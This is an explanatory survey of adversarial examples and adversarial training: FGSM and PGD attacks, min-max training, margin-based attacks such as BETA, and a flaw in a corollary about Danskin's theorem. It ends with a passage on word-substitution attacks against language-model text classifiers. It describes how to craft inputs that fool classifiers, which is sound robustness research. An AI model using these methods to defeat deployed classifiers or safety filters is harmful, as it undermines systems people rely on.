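# PGD as the Universal First-Order Adversary and the Landscape of Inner Maximization

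## Adversarial examples and how projected gradient descent searches for them

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to assign it one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that the classifier labels wrongly because somebody made a small, deliberate change to a picture that it labels correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced such a picture from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The two versions can look identical to the human eye, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) includes this in its definition. In the usual illustration, which Mądry and Kolter give in their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding 0.005 times a pattern that resembles noise, but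 was computed for that network and that photograph, changes the label to "airliner" with 99% confidence.

The most popular way to compute such patterns is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in many small steps, each pushing the network further towards a mistake. Researchers use PGD to measure how well a network resists attack and to train networks on the pictures it produces. How well both uses work depends on how close PGD comes to the worst change an attacker could make.

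### Scores, cross-entropy and the margin

For an input x, the network computes a score for each class, z₁, …, z_K, and returns the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If y is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which is near zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The probability of "cat" is then about 0.67 and the cross-entropy about 0.41. If a change to the picture moves the scores to 1.2, 1.5 and 0, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.38, the cross-entropy rises to 0.98, and the network classifies the picture as "dog".

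The margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, measures the same event more directly, because the network errs exactly when the margin is positive. In the example, it goes from −1 to +0.3. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that if an adversarial example exists, the largest margin the attacker can reach is above zero. Cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two classes. If the true class has probability 0.4, the cross-entropy is 0.92 both when two other classes have probability 0.3 each and the network is right, and when one other class has probability 0.6 and the network is wrong.

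Attackers usually maximize cross-entropy, although their goal is to cause classification errors. The error on each example jumps from 0 to 1 with no slope in between, so a gradient-based method needs a smooth surrogate loss, and cross-entropy is already used in training.

### What the attacker may change

The perturbation set S limits how much an attacker can change the picture. Without a limit, the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the cat with a dog. In most of this literature, S is the L-infinity ball, the set of all changes δ that move no pixel by more than a budget ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Adding these changes to the original picture x gives a box centred on x, with one dimension per pixel. Each pixel value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid picture.

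The budget ε is usually 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 budget lets each colour value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The MNIST budget can be much larger because MNIST images are close to black and white, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. The budget cannot usefully exceed 0.5, since an attacker with any larger budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

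In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call limiting attackers to such a box highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats. They still defend the limit because it makes robustness a well-defined quantity, and because a network that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

Random guessing inside the box is a weak attack. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which left them hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. Random noise pushes some pixels in directions that hurt the classifier and others in directions that help it, and over hundreds of pixels these effects mostly cancel, so an attacker has to know which way to push each pixel.

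### One step along the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights, has one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker uses this gradient to change the picture while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, computes every entry in one pass.

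Goodfellow and colleagues turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. Near x, the linear approximation of the loss is L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i. The budget caps each δᵢ separately, so a large change to one pixel doesn't limit the change to another. The attacker can therefore discard the sizes of the entries and change every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, however small its gᵢ. This raises the approximate loss by ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ|, the largest increase possible within the budget.

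A classifier with two inputs, a and b, is enough to show the whole calculation. Its score is 3a − b − 0.7, and it predicts the true class when the score is positive. (With two classes one score is enough, and the margin is its negative.) At the point (0.5, 0.5) the score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the classifier is right. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can move the point anywhere in the square where a and b are both between 0.4 and 0.6.

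The loss rises as the score falls, and the score falls when a decreases (weight +3) or b increases (weight −1), so the sign of the loss gradient is (−1, +1). FGSM moves to (0.4, 0.6), where the score is 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the classifier is wrong. The score drops by 0.4, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (3 + 1), and no point in the square gives a larger drop. The scores at the other three corners are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7.

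Using the sign of the gradient lets the attacker reach a score of −0.1. An attacker who moved along the raw gradient, three parts in a to one part in b, would use up the budget in a when b had moved only 0.033, and would stop at a score of −0.033. The example also shows that random guessing is weak. The misclassified region is a triangle in one corner with 1/24 of the square's area, so even with two inputs a random point finds the error only about once in 24 tries.

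For a linear score, one step gives the exact maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if the weights have average magnitude m and there are n pixels, the score can shift by ε·m·n, which grows with n while the change to any single pixel stays the same. In their test on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

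### Many steps: PGD

Most deep networks are only piecewise linear across the box. They are built from units that pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, and the gradient changes as changes to the picture switch units on or off. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and then moves to a corner of the box where that gradient may no longer be correct.

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient again after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with steps of a single grey level out of 255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update under the name PGD and started it from random points:

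xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative, though "ascent" would be the better word. The symbol Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For a box, this takes one comparison per pixel. If a pixel started at 0.50 with ε = 0.1 and a step carries it to 0.62, the projection puts it back at 0.60. A pixel that started at 0.95 can rise only to 1, the maximum brightness.

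On the linear example with α = 0.04, PGD moves from the original point to (0.46, 0.54) and then to (0.42, 0.58). The third step lands at (0.38, 0.62), and the projection returns it to (0.40, 0.60). The scores at the three resulting points are 0.14, −0.02 and −0.1. Further steps don't change the point. PGD takes three times as much computation as FGSM to reach the same point, and it can't do better on a linear score.

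The random start adds a random change, drawn from inside the box, before the first step. A made-up case with a single input shows what it is for. Let t be the change to that input, with ε = 0.1, and let the margin be

−0.1 + 0.5t + 4 · max(0, −t − 0.05)

The last term is one unit of a network, and it is zero unless t is below −0.05. At t = 0 the slope is +0.5, so an attack that starts at the original input moves right and ends at t = 0.1, where the margin is −0.05 and the classifier is still correct. That point is a local maximum because no small permitted move increases the margin. At t = −0.1, the margin is +0.05 and the classifier is wrong. FGSM misses this error, and so does PGD from the original input, no matter how many steps it takes. PGD finds the error if it starts below −0.05, where the slope is negative and it moves left. A quarter of the interval is below −0.05, so one random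 start succeeds with probability 1/4, and ten independent restarts all fail with probability of about 6%.

A real image has hundreds or thousands of input values, and its loss has more local maxima across the box than anyone can list. Szegedy and colleagues described the exact search as hard in general and used an approximation. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues acknowledge that much larger maxima may exist that PGD cannot find.

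Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2 (on the 0–255 scale) on CIFAR-10. A pixel can therefore move at most 0.4 on MNIST, where the box is 0.6 wide, and at most 14 on CIFAR-10, where it is 16 wide. If a pixel starts near one face of the box and needs to reach the opposite face, the run may stop before it gets there, so short runs miss some adversarial examples only because they start too far away.

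### What a failed attack proves

The robust accuracy of a network is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists in S. Measuring it exactly would require determining, for every input, whether the box contains any misclassified point. Researchers normally report the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack.

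The two numbers can differ in one direction only. When an attack succeeds, it hands over a picture, and anyone can run the network on that picture and confirm the mistake. When it fails, the box may be free of errors or the attack may have overlooked one. An overlooked one is a missed error: a test input that has an adversarial example within the budget which the attack did not find. So

accuracy under attack = true robust accuracy + share of missed errors

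and every attack, however strong, yields an upper bound. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attach the same caveat to their own measurements, since more powerful attacks may remain undiscovered.

The bound moves a good deal with the effort behind it. Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks that they had trained to withstand PGD, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on the 0–255 scale on CIFAR-10:

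| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, shorter run | PGD, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.2% (40 steps, one start) | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% (7 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

All of these attack figures are upper bounds on the robust accuracy of the same fixed networks. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the gap between the last two columns means that the shorter run missed at least 390 errors. We can't tell from the table how many the longer run missed. Croce and Hein later ran a stronger combination of attacks on more than 50 published networks, and in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 networks, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

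An attack can expose an error without finding the maximizer, because any point in the box with a positive margin is misclassified. If the worst margin in the box is far above zero, a mediocre search usually finds such a point. The result is less certain when the highest margin PGD finds is slightly below zero, because a somewhat better maximum elsewhere in the box could be positive. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that gradient-based attacks will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does. Even if they are right, there may be better maxima that gradients do not lead to, and the final loss value from a PGD run does not show how close it is to the true worst case.

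## Training against the worst case as a min-max problem

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the average loss on unmodified pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each picture with the largest loss an attacker could cause there, and search for weights that make the average of those small:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the pictures x and labels y that the network will face, and in practice a training set stands in for them. Finding the maximum for one picture is the inner maximization, and choosing θ is the outer minimization. The maximum sits inside the average because the attacker chooses δ separately for each picture, after seeing both the picture and the weights.

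### Where the objective came from

Minimizing a maximum is much older than neural networks. The University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald* traces minimax decision rules to a 1939 paper by Wald, a statistician. The risk of a rule for drawing conclusions from data is its expected loss, which depends on facts about the world that the statistician doesn't know. A minimax rule is one whose largest risk is as small as possible. Wald (1950), *Statistical Decision Functions*, has a section on such rules. Another University of St Andrews account says opinions differ on how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. Robust optimization later applied the same principle to design problems where the data are known only to lie in some set and the solution must work for every point in it.

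Two papers applied this to deep networks in 2015. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues wrote the objective above with a sum over training examples instead of an average. They credit Goodfellow and colleagues with an earlier min-max formulation, used mainly to explain a regularizing effect in logistic regression. *Understanding Adversarial Training* linked adversarial training to robust optimization and described training as alternating between maximizing over perturbations and minimizing over weights. When Mądry and colleagues used the formula two years later, their new claim was that PGD solves the inner problem well enough for the formula to work on deep networks.

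### FGSM training and PGD training

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, the score be w·x, and the loss be log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The worst change in the box lowers y w·x by ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ|. The largest loss is therefore log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ|)), which training can minimize directly.

Deep networks have no such formula, so training has to approximate. FGSM training replaces the loss around each picture with its linear approximation, solves that simpler problem exactly, and trains on the result. PGD training makes a new linear approximation after every small step. The rest of the procedure is the same. For each batch of pictures, the attack runs against the current weights, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked pictures, and one update changes the weights. The next batch faces a slightly different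 network and needs new perturbations. With seven PGD steps, a weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training. (Danskin's theorem is what justifies treating the gradient at the attacked picture as the gradient of the worst-case loss, provided the attack has found a maximizer.)

### What a small worst-case loss guarantees

Mądry and colleagues argue that if ρ(θ) is close to zero, no permitted attack will fool the network, because the loss is small for every δ in S. When a network misclassifies a picture, it gives some other class at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, about 0.693. A picture whose largest loss over S is below 0.693 therefore has no adversarial example. The share of pictures that the network misclassifies for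 some δ in S is at most ρ(θ)/0.693, so a ρ(θ) of 0.07 would limit that share to about 10%.

This argument requires the true maximum. An attack that misses it finds a loss below ρ(θ), which can't serve as an upper bound on errors. In the one-input example, PGD from the original input ends at a margin of −0.05, while the margin at the other end of the interval is +0.05. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(margin)), so PGD finds a loss of 0.668 and the input appears safe. The true maximum is 0.718, at a point that the classifier gets wrong.

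Training can make the gap much wider because it lowers the loss the attack finds, which it can do either by removing errors or by making the attack fail to find them. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM perturbations at the usual budget of 8/255. At the end of training, the network correctly classified 94.2% of FGSM-perturbed test images but only 75.4% of unmodified ones. Ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

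### Min-max solutions and equilibria

A min-max solution is a θ whose worst-case loss is as small as possible, given that the attacker responds to it. Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem, but a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a stronger condition. It is a pair of choices, one by the attacker and one by the defender, such that neither would gain by changing its own choice alone.

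Suppose the defender picks a number θ between −1 and 1, the attacker picks δ in the same range, and the loss is (θ − δ)². The min-max solution is θ = 0, where the worst-case loss is 1. This solution is not part of an equilibrium, because if the attacker answers with δ = 1, the defender would rather move to θ = 1. If the two sides then take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move, the defender goes to 1, the attacker to −1, the defender to −1, the attacker to 1, and so on forever. The defender's worst-case loss is 4 at both θ = 1 and θ = −1, and the defender never returns to θ = 0.

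Sion's minimax theorem (1958) guarantees that an equilibrium exists when the loss is convex in the minimizer's variable and concave in the maximizer's, and both choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) uses the theorem to swap a minimum and a maximum in a different learning problem. Even when an equilibrium exists, alternating best replies may not reach it. If the loss in the example were θ · δ, the equilibrium would be θ = δ = 0, but best replies would still jump between −1 and 1 forever. The loss of a deep network is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the picture, so the theorem does not apply. General results on computation are not encouraging either, as the title of *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) indicates.

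The cycling also occurs in classification. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier with the regularized hinge loss of a support vector machine. Each input feature has mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other. The paper calls a feature non-robust if μ is no larger than ε, because the attacker can push the two class means past each other. For example, suppose μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the worst attack moves the positive class's mean from 0.01 to −0.01, and a classifier fitted to the attacked data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then moves the mean to 0.03 instead, and the next classifier's weight is positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if the data have enough features with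 a mean below ε/2 and the regularization is strong enough.

The game has an equilibrium, in which the classifier is unique and ignores every non-robust feature. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is milder than the worst-case attack and shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean. After this shift, the feature carries no information about the class on average, so the classifier gains nothing by using it.

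In a synthetic test with one robust feature that matches the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust features, alternating best responses between the classifier and the adversary produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unmodified data and 0% robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues also substituted the formula for the worst-case perturbation into the loss and minimized the result, which for a linear classifier means minimizing ρ(θ) itself (plus the regularizer). Both accuracies were then 70%.

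This problem probably doesn't carry over very far to PGD training, because it depends on how much the defender's weights change between attacks, and PGD training normally makes one update per batch of fresh attacks. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. With five weight updates between attacks, alternating training had about 20% robust accuracy after ten rounds, while direct minimization had about 80%. With one update between attacks, the two methods did about equally well.

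### When the largest loss is not an error

So far the worst case has meant the largest cross-entropy, and with three or more classes the change that produces it can be harmless. Suppose two permitted changes to a picture lead to these probabilities:

| | True class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | right |
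| Change 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |

If these are the only options, an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy perfectly picks change 1, which doesn't cause a misclassification. The attack therefore misses the adversarial example, change 2. An attacker who maximizes the margin finds it, because the margin is positive for change 2 and negative for change 1.

With K classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 means the network's prediction is correct. A cross-entropy above log K means it is wrong, because the true class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have more. Between these values, whether the prediction is correct depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes. This range doesn't exist with two classes, but it runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten and widens as classes are added. Robey and colleagues use this to show that, given enough classes,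 a harmless change can have an arbitrarily large cross-entropy while a harmful one stays near log 2.

They also give a linear classifier for which this happens, so a complicated loss surface isn't needed. Its three scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the first class is the true one, and the attacker can move the input (0, −1) by a straight-line distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is largest, at 0.97, when the attacker moves the full distance along x₂ to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. Moving diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.92. In an L-infinity box with ε = 0.8, the attacker could change both coordinates by 0.8, and maximizing cross-entropy would find an error at a corner. How often maximizing cross-entropy misses an available error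 thus depends on the shape of S as well as on the network.

Robey and colleagues conclude that using cross-entropy in place of the error count "voids all guarantees" on robustness, but their examples don't support so strong a conclusion. If training brings the largest cross-entropy on a picture below 0.693, no change in the box causes an error. In the table, training on change 1 lowers its loss, and once that loss is below 0.80, change 2 becomes the maximizer and training switches to it. The objection matters when training can't bring the loss that low. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget still fail on about half of the test images under attack, so their average worst-case loss is far from zero, and part of the training effort goes into changes that cause no error.

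### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

To fix this, Robey and colleagues give the attacker and defender different objectives. The defender should minimize an upper bound on the error count, such as suitably scaled cross-entropy, so that pushing it down also pushes errors down. The attacker should maximize a quantity that can be large only when there is an error, and they choose the margin. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the attacker's gain isn't equal to the defender's loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this argument.

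Robey and colleagues prove that an attacker who finds the largest margin over all wrong classes and all δ in S finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, because the network errs exactly when the margin is positive. With this objective, a perfect attacker never chooses a harmless perturbation when a harmful one exists, but an imperfect attacker can still miss an error.

Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

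1. For each wrong class j, start from a random point in the box.
2. Take repeated gradient steps that raise the score of class j minus the score of the true class, and project back into the box after each step.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin over all the wrong classes.

Training then takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on that one perturbation. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per image, so ten-step BETA needs about nine times the attack computation of ten-step PGD.

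Attacks that aim at errors date from the start of this literature. Huang and colleagues proposed one that estimates, for each wrong class, the smallest change to the input that would make the model choose that class, and then moves the input in the direction of the smallest of these changes. On MNIST it was consistently but only slightly more damaging than their attack on the loss. They did not train with it because it took K times as much computation.

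Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including TRADES and MART, which are modifications of PGD training. They attacked each trained network with FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The lowest of the five accuracies is the tightest upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. In the table, the "best" network is the one selected during training using a held-out validation set.

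| Training method | No attack, best | Lowest under attack, best | Lowest under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Among the best networks, ten-step BETA is 0.7 points ahead of PGD and 0.5 behind MART, a small gain for nine times the work. Its accuracy without an attack is the highest in the table. The clear difference is in robust overfitting, shown in the last column. With PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls. PGD loses 4.2 points this way, and BETA loses 0.2.

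Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong attack objective causes robust overfitting. It may, but BETA also runs nine searches where PGD runs one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra searches from that of the new objective. Keeping the best checkpoint from a PGD run already avoids most of the loss in robustness.

BETA does better as a tool for measuring robustness. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, and ran about five times faster on average. With the same number of steps, a version of APGD that also targets individual wrong classes matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks, so the gain isn't specific to BETA.

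### A loss with a convergence guarantee

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, start from the same objection and prove a theorem about PGD. For two classes, let z be the score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), so that the network is right when z is positive. Their attacker maximizes the reflected loss, −log(1 + e^z), instead of the cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−z)). The reflected loss is concave in z and never exceeds the error count.

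Both losses rise as z falls, so with two classes they have the same maximizers, but their slopes differ. At z = 5, where the network is confidently right, the slope's size is 0.007 for cross-entropy and 0.993 for the reflected loss. An attack that takes steps in proportion to the raw gradient therefore hardly moves under cross-entropy, while an attack that uses only the gradient's signs behaves the same under both losses. Mianjy and Arora's results fit this. They attacked a small network trained in the ordinary way to tell 0s from 1s. FGSM caused 23.6% errors with either loss. PGD under an L2 budget, which limits the straight-line length of δ, caused 0.3% errors with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss.

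The convergence theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which pass on positive values and multiply negative ones by a constant α. It assumes that some attack within an L2 budget ν fools the network by at least β, where β must be at least 2ν(1 − α) if the output weights are at the standard scale. PGD on the reflected loss then finds a perturbation that gives the wrong class at least half the probability it has under the best attack, minus a term inversely proportional to the number of steps. This does not guarantee that PGD fools the network. If the best attack gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9, PGD is guaranteed to reach only about 0.45, which leaves the network's prediction correct.

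A second theorem covers the whole of training and assumes that a linear classifier could separate the two classes with a gap γ larger than ν. For any chosen τ, training then brings the share of inputs with a β-sized error below 2τ after a number of weight updates proportional to 1/((γ − ν)²τ²). The result holds for any number of hidden units, but it covers errors smaller than β only if the network is linear. Starting with smaller output weights allows a smaller β, but never zero, because an attack that only just succeeds can take arbitrarily many steps to find.

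These are strong assumptions, and data that a linear classifier can separate don't require a neural network. Earlier, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training converges for very wide networks. But as Mianjy and Arora point out, the proof bounds the loss under whatever attack was used in training and doesn't address how close that attack comes to maximizing the loss.

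With more than two classes, the attacker must choose which wrong class to target. Mianjy and Arora target the most probable one, and they show with a small example that this can fail. Let the scores be 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, and let the input be (1, 0), with the first class true and an L2 budget of 0.3. The second class is the most probable wrong class, but its score can never exceed the first class's, because 2x₁ stays above x₁ throughout the permitted region. The third class starts with the lowest score, but raising x₂ to 0.3 lifts its score to 3, above the first class's 2. BETA would find this error, since it tries every class. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 32 attack steps, accuracy under PGD was 48.8% after training with the reflected loss and 48.9% after training with cross-entropy.

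## Danskin's theorem and the gradient used in adversarial training

Each weight update in PGD training steps against the gradient of the loss at the attacked picture, with the attacker's change δ held fixed. But the goal is to lower the largest loss over S, and δ is the maximizer only for the current weights. When the weights change, the maximizer can change too, and the gradient doesn't account for this. Mądry and colleagues justify the omission with a correct theorem that Danskin published in 1966 and a false corollary of their own.

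### Why the attacker's response can drop out

For a single image, let g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y), and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ in S. The training objective ρ(θ) is the average of φ(θ) over all images.

Let the weight θ and the perturbation δ each range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2. The loss is largest at δ = θ, so its maximum over δ is φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope θ. At θ = 0.6, that slope is 0.6. If the trainer holds δ fixed at 0.6, the loss is 0.6θ − 0.18, which also has slope 0.6, so the trainer gets the correct gradient without calculating how the maximizer changes with θ.

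If θ rises to 0.61 while δ stays at 0.6, the loss goes from 0.18 to 0.186. If the attacker also moves δ to the new maximizer, 0.61, the loss reaches 0.18605. That move accounts for less than 1% of the total increase, and its share shrinks further as the weight change gets smaller. A small move in δ adds almost nothing because the loss is flat as a function of δ at the maximizer.

### The theorem

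Danskin's theorem extends this to many weights and to several maximizers. It has these assumptions:

- S is compact, which for a set of pixel changes means closed and bounded. The L-infinity box qualifies.
- g is continuous, and for every δ in S it is differentiable in θ.
- The weight gradient ∇θg(θ, δ) varies continuously with both θ and δ.

Let S\*(θ) be the set of maximizers at θ. The theorem then gives the slope of φ in any direction h:

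φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S\*(θ) of h · ∇θg(θ, δ)

The dot product h · ∇θg(θ, δ) is the rate at which the loss at a given δ changes when the weights move along h. If several maximizers are tied, their losses change at different rates, and the formula gives the rate for the one that rises fastest, which becomes the new worst case.

If δ\* is the only maximizer, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇θg(θ, δ\*), which is the gradient the trainer computes at the attacked picture. The update is then ordinary gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

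### The error in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues wanted a result that also covers ties. In Corollary A.2, they claim that for any maximizer δ̄, the vector −∇θg(θ, δ̄), if nonzero, is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss.

Their proof sets h = ∇θg(θ, δ̄) and applies the theorem. Since δ̄ is one of the maximizers, the maximum in the formula is at least h · h = ‖h‖², which is positive. They conclude that −h is a descent direction.

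The inequality is correct, but it concerns the slope along +h. If φ were differentiable, its slope along −h would be the same number with the opposite sign, and the conclusion would follow. A maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at θ = 0. Along −h, the formula gives

φ′(θ; −h) = − min over δ in S\*(θ) of h · ∇θg(θ, δ)

This is negative only if h has a positive dot product with the weight gradient at every maximizer. Mądry and colleagues check this condition only for δ̄.

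*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) pointed out the error six years later. Volkan Cevher, a coauthor, gives the paper's counterexample in a lecture on the work of Robey and colleagues. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the weight gradient is 1, and by the corollary lowering θ should lower the worst-case loss. But moving to θ = −0.1 raises it from 0 to 0.1, because the attacker switches to δ = −1. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but can't turn it into a decrease.

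This refutes the corollary but isn't a serious problem for training. The weight was already optimal, and the next update, computed at δ = −1, would move it back to zero.

The corollary can also fail where a better direction exists. Suppose a network has two weights and the attacker has two maximizers, A and B, with equal losses. The weight gradient is (1, 0) at A and (−2, 1) at B. The table shows how fast each loss changes when the trainer steps against various vectors.

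| Step against | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the gradient at A | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| (−2, 1), the gradient at B | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5), their average | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The usual update raises the worst-case loss whichever maximizer the attack returns. Averaging the two gradients with equal weights doesn't help either. The shortest vector in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages, is (0.1, 0.3), which is 0.7 times the gradient at A plus 0.3 times the gradient at B.

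In general, a step against the shortest vector d in the hull lowers the loss at every maximizer, provided d is not zero. Every gradient v in the hull satisfies v · d ≥ ‖d‖², since otherwise a small move from d towards v would produce a shorter vector. The loss at each maximizer therefore falls at a rate of at least ‖d‖², which is 0.1 here. If d is zero, no direction lowers all the losses at once. For example, d is zero for the loss θδ at θ = 0, where the hull is the interval from −1 to 1.

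### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), based on a correct reading of the theorem. Judging by the example with A and B, such a method needs several maximizers for each picture, the weight gradient at each one, and a combination of those gradients that lowers the loss at every maximizer. Each additional maximizer requires another attack run, and the attack is already the part of PGD training that takes the most computation.

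Latorre and colleagues report that DDi finds better directions than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, training with DDi was more stable, and robustness rose faster early in training in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread over the current batch. PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and they acknowledge that current theory can't explain why.

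The theory does not cover networks with ReLU units and batch normalization. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some weights. Batch normalization makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the other images in the batch, so the maximization no longer splits into a separate problem for each image. Most image classifiers in this literature use both, so a correct descent direction has not yet produced a better training method for them.

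Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) later found a different problem in tests on text, reported in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained language models to classify film reviews and attacked them with TextFooler, which replaces words. DDi rescales the gradient before each update, and in these experiments the rescaling made the model almost 100% confident in every answer. An attack that looks for words whose replacement lowers the confidence then has very little information to guide its search.

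Raina and colleagues removed this obstacle by dividing the model's scores by a constant before the softmax, which lowers the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. They ran the attack on this less confident model and tested the resulting texts on the original one.

| Training method | No attack | TextFooler | TextFooler with softened scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | not needed |
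| Ordinary, rescaled gradient | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
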